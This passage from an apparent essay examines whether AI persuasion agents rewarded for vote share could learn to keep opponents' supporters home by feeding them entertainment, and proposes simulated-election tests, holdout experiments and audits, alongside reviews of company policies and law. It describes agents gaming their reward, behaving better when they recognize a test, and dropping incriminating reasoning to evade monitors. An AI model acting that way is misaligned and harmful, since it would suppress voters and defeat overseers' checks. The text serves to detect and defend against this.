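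If Nix was right, the campaign could lower turnout on one side while showing everyone the same billboards and painted walls, because that side's voters were more likely to act on the message. Distraction could work the same way if one side's voters were more easily tempted to stay in. An auditor who compared only what each side received would find nothing wrong, because the difference would be in how the two sides responded.

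The opposition won the election in May 2010, and Cambridge Analytica's political arm claimed credit on its website. The results give little support to that claim. Turnout rose by 3.7 points, to 69.9%. In 2007, the two main opposition parties had run separately and lost, despite winning 53% of the vote between them. In 2010 they ran as part of one coalition, which took 60% of the vote and 29 of the 41 seats. The alliance alone explains much of the victory.

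Higher turnout overall does not rule out lower turnout among young Afro-Trinidadians. The governing party's votes fell from about 30% of registered voters in 2007 to under 28%, and some of those supporters may have stayed home. They may equally have switched sides after three terms of the same prime minister. Without turnout by age and ethnicity, the election results can't separate the two. SCL had every reason to exaggerate, since it had taken the work in the hope of a contract worth several million dollars. (It never got the contract, because Nix argued with the party leader during his slide presentation and had to be escorted out.)

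### Merkel and the quiet campaign

The well-known party strategy closest to distraction is probably "asymmetric demobilization", German commentators' term for how Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats campaigned from 2009 onwards. The party made no attacks, avoided sharp conflict, and adopted positions that its main rivals, the Social Democrats, could have used to rouse their own voters. For example, Merkel's government decided in 2011 to phase out nuclear power. In June 2017, a few months before an election, she opened the way for a free vote in parliament on same-sex marriage. The measure passed within days, and the issue disappeared from the campaign.

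In the calculus of voting, this reduces B, the gain from having the preferred side win. A Social Democrat who expects Merkel to govern tolerably has less reason to vote. In Matějka and Tabellini's model, such a voter also has less reason to follow the campaign. Distraction instead raises C, the value of doing something else, but the voter's experience may be much the same. Nobody mentions staying home, every message is acceptable, and the election becomes a lower priority.

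The 2009 result fits the theory. Turnout fell from 77.7% to 70.8%, the lowest in any federal election up to then. The Social Democrats dropped from 34.2% of the vote to 23.0%. The Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party lost about two million votes, but their share only fell from 35.2% to 33.8%. If as many people had voted as in 2005, the same number of votes would have given them 31.0%, so lower turnout reduced their loss of vote share, as in the example of the little town.

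But abstention does not explain most of the Social Democrats' losses. They lost 6.2 million votes, while the total number of valid votes fell by only 3.9 million, and smaller parties together gained more than four million. The Social Democrats had also just spent four years as Merkel's junior partners in government, after passing unpopular welfare reforms, so their supporters had reasons to leave that were unrelated to her campaign style. Turnout had already been falling since 1998.

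Later elections fit this explanation even less well. In 2013, Merkel campaigned in much the same reassuring way, but turnout rose slightly and her parties gained about 3.5 million votes, which looks like persuasion. In 2017, turnout rose by almost five percentage points while her share fell to 32.9%, partly because the far-right Alternative for Germany brought back many former non-voters. Much as in Italy after 2008, a new party could draw on people who had stopped voting. Three elections in one country are too few to show how much the strategy contributed to these results.

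It is also hard to prove that demobilization was the aim. Martin Schulz, the Social Democrats' candidate in 2017, called the strategy an attack on democracy, but a party that moves towards its rivals' positions may simply want their supporters' votes. Candidates in Hinich and Ordeshook's model also move towards their rivals' positions, and some voters stay home as a result. A persuasion agent can't rewrite Adams's platform, but it could show Baker's supporters only the parts they already like. Some would switch to Adams, while others would worry less about Adams winning and stay home. An agent rewarded for vote share would be rewarded for both, since both raise Adams's share.

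### Do attacks keep people home?

Most of the messages from 2016 attacked a candidate or politics as a whole, and political scientists have argued for thirty years about whether such attacks lower turnout. In experiments from the early 1990s, Ansolabehere and colleagues placed campaign advertisements in local news broadcasts and found that negative ones reduced people's intention to vote by about five percentage points. Later work mostly failed to confirm this. *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, 2007) combined more than a hundred studies and found no reliable evidence that negative campaigning lowers turnout or is an effective way to win votes. Negative campaigning did slightly reduce trust in government and people's sense that they can influence politics.

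The average effect could be zero even if attacks bring some people out and keep others at home. In *When Does Negativity Demobilize?* (2011), Krupnikov argued that an attack reduces turnout only if it targets a person's preferred candidate after that person has made a choice. Earlier attacks can help people decide, and attacks on the opposing candidate give them no reason to stay home. The "Deterrence" messages met both conditions for people who had already settled on Clinton, as did the same-side attacks in Kim's data. The general finding on negative campaigning is therefore a reason to doubt very large effects, but it does not directly test these campaigns.

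An agent that learned from results could discover such conditions on its own by varying when it showed an attack and to whom. It would then have to divide its budget between discouraging opponents and distracting them. Discouragement directly addresses the decision to vote, but people can recognize an attack and resent it. The evidence so far doesn't establish which keeps more people home.

### Why the record contains so little distraction

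Almost every documented message in these campaigns was about a candidate, a party or the act of voting. Most tried to discourage people from voting. Deception was less common in the best-known cases but easier to prove. In 2016, for example, a Florida man's posts imitated Clinton's campaign and invited people to avoid the line and vote from home. A jury convicted him of conspiracy, but an appeals court overturned the verdict in 2025 because prosecutors had not shown that he knowingly joined one. The Russian agency's cultural posts were similar to distraction in content, and Merkel's campaigns might have worked in a similar way, but neither is known to have kept voters away by occupying their time.

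That absence is weaker evidence than it looks, because investigators find suppression by looking for messages about elections. Kim and colleagues searched for terms that appear in known suppression ads. If someone had paid to show football clips to Clinton supporters in Wisconsin on election day, the search would have missed the clips. Viewers who saw no ads containing those terms would then have been placed in the comparison group, as people who saw no suppression.

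The public learned the intentions behind "Deterrence" and "Do So" from leaked files, a secret recording and former employees' accounts. An agent that learned through rewards to distract voters might leave no such evidence.

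## Testing a persuasion agent before release

Without leaked files or former employees, auditors would have to detect from a trained agent's behaviour whether it was keeping opponents from voting. Developers could test for this before release by having the agent campaign in a simulated election. No such test is known as of December 2026, although researchers have built several of its parts separately.

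### What laboratories and governments measure now

Existing evaluations test whether a model can change people's beliefs or get them to act. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes nine experiments by Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, while others read cards that favoured one side. In the experiments on public policy, the researchers then invited people to sign a petition and to donate part of their bonus. The conversations changed beliefs and produced signatures more often than the cards did, but made no significant difference to donations.

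The study did not measure turnout. It also required participants to stay in the browser window throughout, to keep them from looking up the invented organizations that asked for donations. That rule suits an experiment on persuasion, but it removes the competition for attention that distraction depends on.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the capabilities at which the company's models need extra safeguards. Its threshold for harmful manipulation, which Google calls exploratory, concerns models that could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. This wording could cover an agent that keeps people from voting, since staying home is a change in behaviour. But Google DeepMind (2026) describes the threshold in terms of direct interactions between people and AI, and an agent that picks videos may never talk to the viewer. The framework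 also treats manipulation as misuse, whereas an agent could learn to distract voters without anyone intending it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run larger studies, and its *How do AI models persuade?* summarizes experiments on political attitudes with more than 76,000 participants, 19 models and over 700 issues. In the later petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a task that took some effort, clicking a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the group behind the petition. Talking with the AI added an average of only 2.3 clicks, and the increase was not statistically significant when the child poverty petition was excluded. The large effects on signatures may therefore be a poor guide to effects on voting.

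*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organization FAR.AI, measures how often models try to persuade. In August 2025, four leading models tried almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics. An agent that showed people football clips would not count as trying to persuade them. None of these evaluations measures turnout, so an agent could pass all of them and still keep Baker's supporters at home.

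### An election with something else to do

A test for distraction needs simulated voters with limited time. Suppose each citizen has a preferred candidate, two free hours an evening and a surplus from voting, measured in minutes of spare time as before. The agent fills part of the citizen's feed with campaign arguments, reminders to vote, local news, comedy or sport. Everything the citizen watches uses up some of the two hours, so a good comedy can displace the news. On election day, the citizen votes unless something on the screen is worth more than the surplus.

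The software records preference and turnout separately, at the start, on every simulated day and at the end. A Baker voter who stays home may still prefer Baker, may have lost interest in both candidates, or may now lean towards Adams without caring enough to vote. The agent has left the person's opinion unchanged only in the first case, but all three look the same if only the abstention is recorded.

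| Part of the test | Status | Closest existing work |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens who may abstain on election day | Built | *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* |
| Feeds that differ from person to person | Built | The same simulation |
| Repeated records of each voter's choice of candidate | Built | Bao |
| An agent that trains on simulated votes | Built, without abstention | El and Zou |
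| Separate records of preference and turnout, both free to change | Proposal | – |
| A limited budget of time | Proposal | – |
| Entertainment that the agent can supply | Proposal | – |

Combining the existing parts would take some work. In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, each citizen has a fixed political stance, so no agent could convert anyone. Voters in the other simulation can change candidates, but Bao found that their randomly generated political views seemed mostly unrelated to their choice of candidate. An agent there could hardly have inferred from people's backgrounds who supported Baker, so it could not have learned to target those supporters.

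Developers can run the same simulated citizens through an election twice, once with the agent and once without, which no field experiment can do. The agent should reach everyone in the first run and nobody in the second, because citizens influence each other. In the Facebook simulation, comparing citizens within the same run gave a 3.9-point effect on turnout. Comparing a run in which everyone saw the message about their contacts' plans with one in which nobody did gave 5.6 points, because it also counted the effect on friends.

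### Why totals are not enough

Suppose the simulated town has 1,000 people, of whom 300 vote for Adams, 300 vote for Baker and 400 stay home. After the agent's campaign, Adams gets 306 votes and Baker gets 282. Adams's vote share has risen from 50% to 52.04%, and 12 fewer people have voted. At least three different explanations fit these totals.

| What happened | First story | Second story | Third story |
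|---|---|---|---|
| Baker voters converted | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| Adams supporters mobilized | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Baker voters kept home | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| Adams voters who stayed home | 0 | 0 | 12 |

In the first story, the agent converts three voters, mobilizes three supporters and keeps 15 Baker voters at home. With 600 votes cast and an even race, a conversion adds about 0.17 percentage points to its candidate's vote share, and a mobilized supporter or an opponent kept home adds half that. The conversions therefore contribute about 0.5 points, the mobilized supporters 0.25 and the Baker voters at home 1.25. The total gain is 2.04 points rather than 2.00 because each vote counts for slightly more as the number of voters shrinks. Demobilization accounts for more than 60% of the gain.

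In the second story, the agent changed nobody's mind, and demobilization accounts for about 1.5 of the two points. In the third, the agent kept no opponents home. It was very persuasive and gained three points from conversions, but it lost one by putting off some of Adams's own voters. A developer who saw only the totals could not tell the three agents apart, and the fall in turnout would look equally suspicious in every case.

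Individual records show whether the agent won voters over or kept opponents home. In the first story, they show three people moving from Baker to Adams, three from staying home to Adams, and 15 from Baker to staying home. The best baseline is what the same person did in the run without the agent, since some people would have changed their plans anyway. If ten of the 15 Baker voters also stay home in that run, the agent is responsible for only five of them. Where chance affects the citizens' decisions, two runs will differ even if the agent does nothing, so developers need several runs with the agent and several without.

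### Three agents with different rewards

The records show what happened to the voters, but not why the agent behaved as it did. It might show Baker's supporters a lot of comedy to keep them on the feed long enough to see an argument, rather than to distract them from voting. To find out which, developers could train three copies of the agent in the same electorate, rewarding one for Adams's vote share, one for the number of votes he receives, and one for how many citizens prefer him. Only the reward for vote share increases when a Baker voter stays home.

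Suppose the three agents end up filling people's feeds in the final week as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

| Reward | Entertainment shown to Baker's supporters | Entertainment shown to Adams's supporters | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 65% | 40% | 25 |
| Number of votes for Adams | 50% | 41% | 9 |
| Preference for Adams | 37% | 38% | −1 |

The second agent, which is rewarded for the number of votes, also shows Baker's supporters more entertainment, though its reward doesn't rise when they stay home. It may have stopped trying to persuade the most committed ones and filled their feeds with comedy instead. The signal of demobilization is therefore how much wider the gap is when the reward is vote share rather than the number of votes, and here it is 16 points wider.

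Two further checks would help to confirm the cause. If developers retrain the first agent in an electorate where everyone must vote, the extra gap should disappear. If they start Adams at 70% instead of 50%, it should grow, because an opponent who stays home is then worth more to him. (An agent trained on the margin in votes needs a different check, since a trailing candidate gains from lower turnout on both sides and the gap might never appear.)

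Testing a reward takes more than one training run, because runs with the same reward can produce different strategies. If agents learn distraction in one run out of five on average, a developer who tries five runs has about a one in three chance of never seeing it. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 14 runs.

### What a message-by-message check misses

Developers usually test for manipulation by having a classifier or another language model judge each message. Akbulut and colleagues used this method to check Gemini's replies about public policy for eight cues, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers told the model to use them, and in 8.8% when they gave it only the covert goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on people, so the number of cues did not reliably indicate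 influence even for ordinary persuasion. An entertaining video used to distract opponents from voting contains none of these cues.

A more accurate classifier would not help, because a clip is the same whether the agent sends it to everyone or only to Baker's supporters. Adding distraction to the list of cues would not help either. In Bao's simulations, "Distraction" was already one of the most common labels, and messages received about three labels each on average. An alarm based on that label would go off constantly during an ordinary campaign and still fail to detect a feed full of football.

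### Judging the whole feed

The useful unit of analysis is everything one person saw over several weeks, together with what the agent inferred about that person. Developers could start by plotting the daily gap between how much entertainment each side's supporters saw. If the gap reflects taste, it should stay fairly steady. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation for a gap that widens as the election approaches, peaks while the polls are open and disappears when they close.

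Testers should also check what the agent leaves out. It can keep the amount of entertainment the same and just stop showing Baker's supporters reminders or news about the race. Every item in their feed would still be fine, so testers would miss the omission if they read only that feed and didn't compare it with the one shown to the other side's supporters.

A more direct method is to take one citizen's record, change only the agent's estimate of whom that person supports, and see what the agent shows next. If entertainment rises from 40% to 65% when the label switches from Adams to Baker, the label caused the increase. Developers can then mark the same Baker supporter as having already voted. An agent that has learned to distract opponents from voting should now show this person less entertainment, because distraction can no longer prevent the vote. An agent that has only learned that Baker's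 supporters like football should show as much as before.

Differences in what people see are also far easier to detect than differences in turnout. If the true share of entertainment is 40% for one side and 42% for the other, about 4,800 items shown to each side are enough for the gap to be twice its standard error, provided the agent chooses each item independently. In practice, its choices for the same person will be related, so the test needs more items, but a simulated feed can supply them in minutes. Detecting a 0.33% effect on turnout takes about 176,000 people in each group. Developers can therefore find signs of the strategy in exposure data long before anyone knows whether it works.

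### Can simulated voters stand in for people?

Simulated citizens may not respond to distraction as people do, and they don't reliably predict even what persuades people. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, took 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. Eight language models judged the replies while playing the poster and were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models agreed with each other considerably more than with the posters, so a mixture of models would probably not fix the problem.

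Simulations can also produce effects that people don't show. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a comparison of language models with 156 published studies. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also showed significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Simulated voters could therefore stay home in response to videos that wouldn't keep real voters from voting.

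The test can avoid part of this problem because its subject is the agent. Developers can set the strength of distraction with a simple formula instead of using a language model to estimate how tempting a football match is. The formula also takes so little computation that they can run each election thousands of times. They might start at zero, where any gap must have another cause, and then have each contact keep home 0.33%, 3.3% and finally an absurdly high 20% of the people it reaches.

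Developers should report the weakest distraction effect at which the agent starts to distract Baker's voters. If it doesn't learn to distract them even at 20%, it is unlikely to discover a much smaller effect in a real election, unless it has far more data or options there. If it learns the strategy at 0.33%, the developers should worry, even though nobody knows whether distraction works that well on people. The simulation can't show whether it does, however realistic its citizens sound.

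### An agent that recognizes the test

A capable language model might detect that the election is artificial and behave better than it would in a real one. Developers already consider this possibility when testing for other dangers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The concern doesn't apply to every persuasion agent, since a small system that only ranks videos can't recognize a test.

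If distraction raises the score during training, attempts that avoid it score worse and become less common, whether or not the agent detects signs that it is being tested. Developers should therefore examine the agent's choices throughout training as well as in a final test. They could also have the agent fill gaps in recorded feeds, in the same format it will see after release, so that there are fewer signs of a test.

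Suspicion of being tested would not alone explain a gap that appears only under the vote-share reward, since all three agents start from the same model and see the same electorate, but it could hide one. Finding a gap is therefore stronger evidence than not finding one, and a clean result from a model that can recognize tests should count for little.

### What a turnout penalty would teach

If the test reveals distraction, subtracting points from the reward when total turnout falls may not fix it, because the agent can easily offset the voters it keeps home by bringing out others. Suppose it keeps 15 Baker voters home and brings out 15 extra Adams supporters. Adams wins by 315 votes to 285, or 52.5%, and turnout is still 600. Penalizing lower turnout among Baker's supporters would prevent this, but only for those whom the developers have classified correctly. The agent would then do best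 by concentrating on Baker supporters not recorded as such.

Penalties also tend to work better on some behaviours than on others. Wei and colleagues deducted 0.3 points for each misaligned strategy, which mostly reduced coercive strategies such as threats. Distortive strategies, such as false information, were harder to remove.

Penalizing an agent for writing "keep Baker's voters busy" in its reasoning can make the problem harder to detect, because the agent may learn to leave out the sentence and still distract those voters.

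Changing the reward to the share of all eligible people who vote for Adams is safer, because it removes the reason to distract anyone. The drawback for the campaign is that this reward values converting a Baker voter no more than mobilizing an Adams supporter, although a conversion also takes a vote from Baker. Developers should still compare the two sides' feeds, but keep that comparison out of the reward. If they trained the agent to close the gap in entertainment, it could show everyone the same amount of football and stop showing reminders to Baker's supporters.

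## Measuring the effect in a real election

Researchers can use a simulated election to detect whether an agent tries to distract Baker's supporters, but they need a real one to measure whether the distraction keeps any of them from voting. The strongest design uses a random holdout group and official records of who voted.

### What a holdout group measures

Suppose the agent runs a feed for a few million voters. Before the campaign starts, the operator randomly assigns some of them to a holdout group, which gets an ordinary feed that the agent doesn't control. After the election, an analyst looks up both groups in the turnout records. Because the groups were chosen at random, if turnout differs by more than chance can explain, the agent caused the difference.

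The analyst then repeats the comparison separately for likely Adams supporters and likely Baker supporters, because opposite effects on the two groups could cancel out in the combined result. The analyst assigns people to these groups using predictions from before the campaign, because the agent may change whom people support.

Because ballots are secret, a holdout of this kind can detect demobilization but not conversion. Aggarwal and colleagues faced this limit in their experiment on advertising for Joe Biden. The Trump supporters who stayed home may have come to think less of Trump, or may have kept their opinion of him but lost enthusiasm, and turnout records don't show which happened.

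Researchers can measure the agent's effect on vote share by randomly assigning whole areas to have the agent or not, then comparing their published election results. *Does Digital Advertising Affect Vote Choice?* (Coppock, Green and Porter, 2022) randomized Florida ZIP codes in 2018 and found that Democratic-leaning advertisements, shown more than 1.1 million times, had very small effects. If vote share typically varies by three points between areas for other reasons, detecting a half-point effect takes about 565 areas with the agent and 565 without.

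A holdout is also easier to defend than an experiment that sets out to distract people, because it only removes people from a system that would have reached them anyway. *Experiments in Social Media* (2019) argues that Facebook's 2010 voting reminders may have changed the result of some close races, although nobody designed them to. Deliberately keeping voters home for research would be much worse.

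### How many voters it takes

When turnout is near 50%, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / δ² ≈ 3.92/δ²,

where δ is the change in turnout, written as a proportion. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning that it would detect a true effect of that size four times in five.

| Change in turnout | People in each group | Total for one comparison | Total to compare two parties |
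|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9,800 | 19,600 | 78,000 |
| 0.5 points | 157,000 | 314,000 | 1.3 million |
| 0.33 points | 360,000 | 720,000 | 2.9 million |
| 0.1 points | 3.9 million | 7.8 million | 31 million |

The last column is for detecting a difference of that size between the effects on Adams's and Baker's supporters. It takes four times as many people because each party has only half the sample, and the uncertainty in both estimates counts. (The earlier figure of 176,000 per group for a 0.33-point effect was for a weaker standard, under which a study would miss a true effect about half the time.)

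The study can use fewer people if it adjusts for past voting, because people who voted last time usually vote again. If past voting explains 30% of the variation in turnout, the study needs about 30% fewer people. An operator with a huge audience can also keep the holdout, the group that doesn't receive the agent's feed, fairly small. If millions of people receive the feed, a holdout of about 78,000 is enough to detect a half-point difference in turnout.

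Outside auditors are much less able to measure the effect. Velez and colleagues drew on voter files with email addresses for 13.1 million people in three states. Of the people they invited, 7,099 started the first survey and 3,160 were randomly assigned. The smallest change in turnout that an experiment could detect with a sample of that size, split into two equal groups, is about five percentage points, and nobody expects football clips to have an effect that large.

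Working with a platform helps, but the sample may still be too small. Allcott and colleagues' study of removing political advertisements drew on 36,906 Facebook users and found no detectable effect on turnout among Democrats or Republicans. Even with that many people split equally between two groups, a comparison that didn't adjust for past voting could reliably detect only effects of about 1.5 points or more, and the sample for each party was smaller. Such a study could easily miss an effect of 0.33 points, which is enough to make cheap distraction worthwhile in the main example. To find an effect that small, auditors need either the operator's cooperation or a legal right to its data.

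### Two million voters and a lost list

The Biden experiment shows that even a large holdout can be too small to reliably detect differences between groups of voters. Acronym, the left-leaning group that ran the advertisements, set up the holdout to measure its own performance. The final analysis compared 1,711,547 people in the advertising group with 287,735 in the holdout. The average effect on turnout had a standard error of 0.12 percentage points, so the study could reliably detect an average effect of about 0.34 points. The difference in the effect between Biden and Trump supporters would have to be about 0.9 points to be reliably detected, more than the 0.7 points the researchers found.

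Facebook matched only about 60% of the advertising group to accounts and did not reveal which people it had matched, so the researchers had to count everyone assigned to see the advertisements, including those who never did. If only 60% of a group can receive a treatment, the measured effect shrinks to 60% of its true size, and the study needs 2.8 times as many people to detect it.

Errors in predicting party support also make the effect harder to detect. Aggarwal and colleagues didn't know the party registration of 72% of the voters, so they used a score that estimated support for Trump. Suppose an agent lowers turnout by 0.5 points among Baker's supporters and not at all among Adams's, and the predictions are right for 80% of each side. With equal numbers on both sides, turnout falls by 0.4 points among predicted Baker supporters and by 0.1 points among predicted Adams supporters. The measured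 gap is then 0.3 points instead of 0.5, so the study again needs 2.8 times as many people to detect it.

The operator, Acronym, also lost some of the records. It saved the names of the people in the holdout but not the full list of people it meant to reach. The researchers could analyse only the part of that list that an employee happened to have kept, which left out everyone over 55. An auditor should therefore have the operator deposit both lists with an independent organization before the campaign begins.

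The plan should also cover when people vote. The gap between the two sides was 1.0 point in Biden's favour for early voting and 0.3 points in Trump's favour for voting in person. Aggarwal and colleagues had not planned this comparison and treat it as exploratory. An auditor looking for distraction on election day should specify the comparison in advance, because a fall in early voting would point towards lost information or discouragement instead.

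### When there is no holdout

Without access to a holdout, auditors can ask volunteers to donate their feeds or install software that logs them, as Kim and colleagues did in 2016. This records what the volunteers saw, and with their consent auditors can look up whether they voted. But, as in that study, what they saw was not randomly assigned. Volunteers may also follow politics more closely than other users.

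Test accounts avoid that problem when measuring exposure. An auditor can create pairs of accounts that watch the same sport and comedy but follow different candidates, then record how their feeds diverge. If the auditor randomly picks which account in each pair follows Baker, any consistent difference between the feeds must come from how the system responds to the candidate followed. But these accounts can't vote, so they can't be used to measure the effect on turnout, and a system that relies on years of personal history may not classify them as Baker supporters.

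If a company releases an assistant in some regions a year before others, researchers can look for an effect on turnout by comparing how it changed in each group, as economists did with television and broadband. With a dozen regions, the comparison could detect only a large effect. Companies also release most app store products to a whole country on one day, which leaves no regions to compare.

### A usable measure of exposure

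For both feeds and test accounts, a good measure is the share of viewing time each group spends on election information as polling day nears, compared with the same group's earlier share. Election information means news about the race, the candidates' positions, reminders to vote and instructions on how to do so. Viewing time is a better unit than the number of items because ten short clips may take up less attention than one long report.

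Suppose election information makes up 4% of what Adams's supporters watch in early summer and 10% in the final week, an increase by a factor of 2.5. Among Baker's supporters, it rises from 3% to 4.5%, a factor of 1.5. If their share had also grown by a factor of 2.5, it would have reached 7.5%, so Baker's supporters are seeing 40% less election information than expected.

Comparing with the earlier level accounts for differences in taste, as long as they don't change as the election approaches. The measure also detects missing reminders to vote, and nobody has to decide whether a particular clip is harmful. Auditors should count voting instructions separately, because many attacks on Baker could otherwise hide the loss of the only reminder.

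A gap is still not proof, because Baker's supporters may be tired of a losing campaign and scroll past the news. Any feed that learns from their behaviour will then show them less of it. The best benchmark is the holdout, where the same supporters receive a feed that the agent doesn't control. Without a holdout, auditors can compare what people saw with what the accounts they follow posted.

If an auditor counts items, about 1,000 independent ones from each side are enough to distinguish 4.5% from 7.5%. A few hundred volunteers may therefore be enough to find a large gap in exposure, although they could not show that the gap changed turnout. The auditor should choose the definition, the earlier period and the final period before looking at the data, to avoid the forking paths that Gelman described.

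### Who or what is responsible?

Entertainment products can lower turnout, as early television did, even if nobody involved cares who wins. A holdout experiment that finds lower turnout among users of a video app therefore shows that the app reduced turnout, but not whether that was its purpose.

The effect may also be unintentionally partisan, for example because the parties' supporters differ in age or language. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, report that AI products gave a refusal, an error or no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. If this kept some Spanish speakers from voting, and most of them favoured one party, that party would lose votes.

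To show that a system is optimizing for votes, an auditor needs evidence that its choices depend on how they affect the vote. The cleanest field test would add another group, whose feed comes from the same kind of agent trained only to maximize viewing time. The results might look like this. (The numbers are invented.)

| Feed | Turnout among Baker's supporters | Turnout among Adams's supporters |
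|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feed, the holdout | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Agent trained on viewing time | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Agent trained on vote share | 58.0% | 59.5% |

Training the agent on viewing time lowers turnout by one point among Baker's supporters and half a point among Adams's, so an entertaining feed already helps Adams slightly. Training it on vote share lowers turnout among Baker's supporters by another point but doesn't lower turnout among Adams's any further. Only this extra point is evidence that the agent optimized for votes. The auditor would still need to see the feeds to tell whether the agent used distraction or attacks on Baker.

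A company is unlikely to run this experiment voluntarily if it expects a damaging result. In that case, auditors can check the training records to see whether election results, turnout files or predictions of party support ever entered the reward. They can also remove the predictions of party support from the system's inputs and see whether the exposure gap closes. To find out whether any person wanted the gap, they would need emails, instructions or testimony.

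### What the chatbot audits of 2026 checked

Researchers examined chatbots closely before the US midterms of November 2026, but mostly checked whether they answered election questions correctly. The largest such audit, by Innovating for the Public Good, had collected 151,872 answers from seven AI products by late October. In a sample from that month, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, try to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

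In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni tested six models in June with questions about ten states. They judged 71% of the English answers to ordinary voter questions accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish answers. They judged the rest incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. Two answers from Meta's model gave election day as 4 November, a day late.

Other audits produced very different error rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* reports that between late 2025 and early 2026, error rates in its own tests fell to zero, from 8.2% for ChatGPT and 6.9% for Google's AI. The audits used different questions and scoring, so these figures can't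 show which audit came closest to what voters see.

Even answers without errors left things out. States United Democracy Center (2026) notes that the two products directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. An audit that counts only false statements would miss these omissions, and it would also miss an agent that keeps election information from Baker's supporters without saying anything false.

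NPR came closer to testing for unequal treatment. Its reporters posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York and asked five chatbots whom to vote for, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, which often included a claim to be in a hurry, four gave candidate lists to the liberal and the conservative, but none gave one to the independent.

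These tests all begin with someone asking about the election, which a distracted voter never does. De la Fuente and colleagues also point out that they asked each question without an account, memory or earlier conversation. This makes the answers easier to compare, but a system can't treat Baker's supporters differently if it can't recognize them. None of these audits would detect an assistant that suggested a long film to those supporters at six o'clock on election day.

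Auditors could build a better test from NPR's personas. They could give an assistant two histories that differ only in political leaning, ask it on election day what to do that evening, and count how often it mentions the vote to each persona. They should also ask the same question on an ordinary Tuesday, since the assistant might always recommend more films to one persona.

### What AI companies forbid

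OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) come closest to banning the strategy by name. They forbid political campaigning, election interference and "demobilization activities", but don't define the last term. Its ordinary meaning covers distraction, because it refers to the result, lower turnout, rather than the message.

The company's explanations are narrower. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI promises to act against people who interfere with an election, discourage participation or mislead others about the origin of AI content. An earlier version of the rule, quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI knows its tech might get misused in major elections*, gave as examples false voting information and claims that a vote is meaningless, neither of which covers entertainment.

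OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* also prohibits using the company's models to decide which voter should receive which campaign message, but a clip of last night's goals is not obviously a campaign message. The restriction on inferring people's sensitive attributes may be more useful, since an agent has to work out who supports Baker before it can single them out. But someone who asks a model to choose videos for a list of customers may give no sign that they are Baker's supporters. A company also can't enforce its policy on another developer's open-weight model running on the campaign's own computers.

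Anthropic's rules also cover more than its published tests do. Its *Usage policy update* prohibits uses that disrupt democratic processes or involve targeting voters, which could include showing football only to one side's supporters. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes tests with 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones, and with simulated influence operations that use fake personas and fabricated content. Anthropic also tested whether models could run such an operation without human help, and two models completed more than half of the tasks when the safeguards were removed. None of these published tests measures whether anyone would vote less, or includes an operation with harmless content.

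### American law

US federal law makes it a crime to intimidate, threaten or coerce someone in order to interfere with their vote in a federal election, and the Voting Rights Act also prohibits intimidating voters. Showing someone a comedy involves no intimidation, threats or coercion. Another federal statute forbids spending money to get a person to vote or to withhold their vote. The New York party workers who paid people to stay home would break it today, but a free clip isn't offered in exchange for not voting.

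Prosecutors charged the Florida man who posted false voting instructions under a law against conspiring to deprive people of their rights. That law requires an agreement between at least two people. If an agent found the strategy in training and nobody at the campaign knew, there would be no agreement to prove. Prosecutors would have a stronger case with evidence that staff had noticed the pattern and decided to keep it, but the staff could still argue that showing people football deprives nobody of a right.

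The bills that OpenAI supports would not change this. One would ban knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates, and the other would have a federal agency write voluntary guidelines for election offices. Distraction doesn't require deceptive content and might not mention a candidate. A law restricting harmless entertainment before an election would face serious objections under the First Amendment, which protects films and games as well as political speech.

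### European law

The broadest relevant rule is in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". The duty applies even if the content is true and no one intends harm, so it could cover a feed that lowers turnout with true and harmless clips.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) give that reading some support. They recommend showing official voting information partly "to improve voter turnout", and regularly assessing the effects of recommender systems. But most of the specific measures for recommenders concern disinformation, deceptive AI content or media diversity. A platform could fully follow the advice on false content without ever checking whether entertainment had displaced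 election news for one party's supporters.

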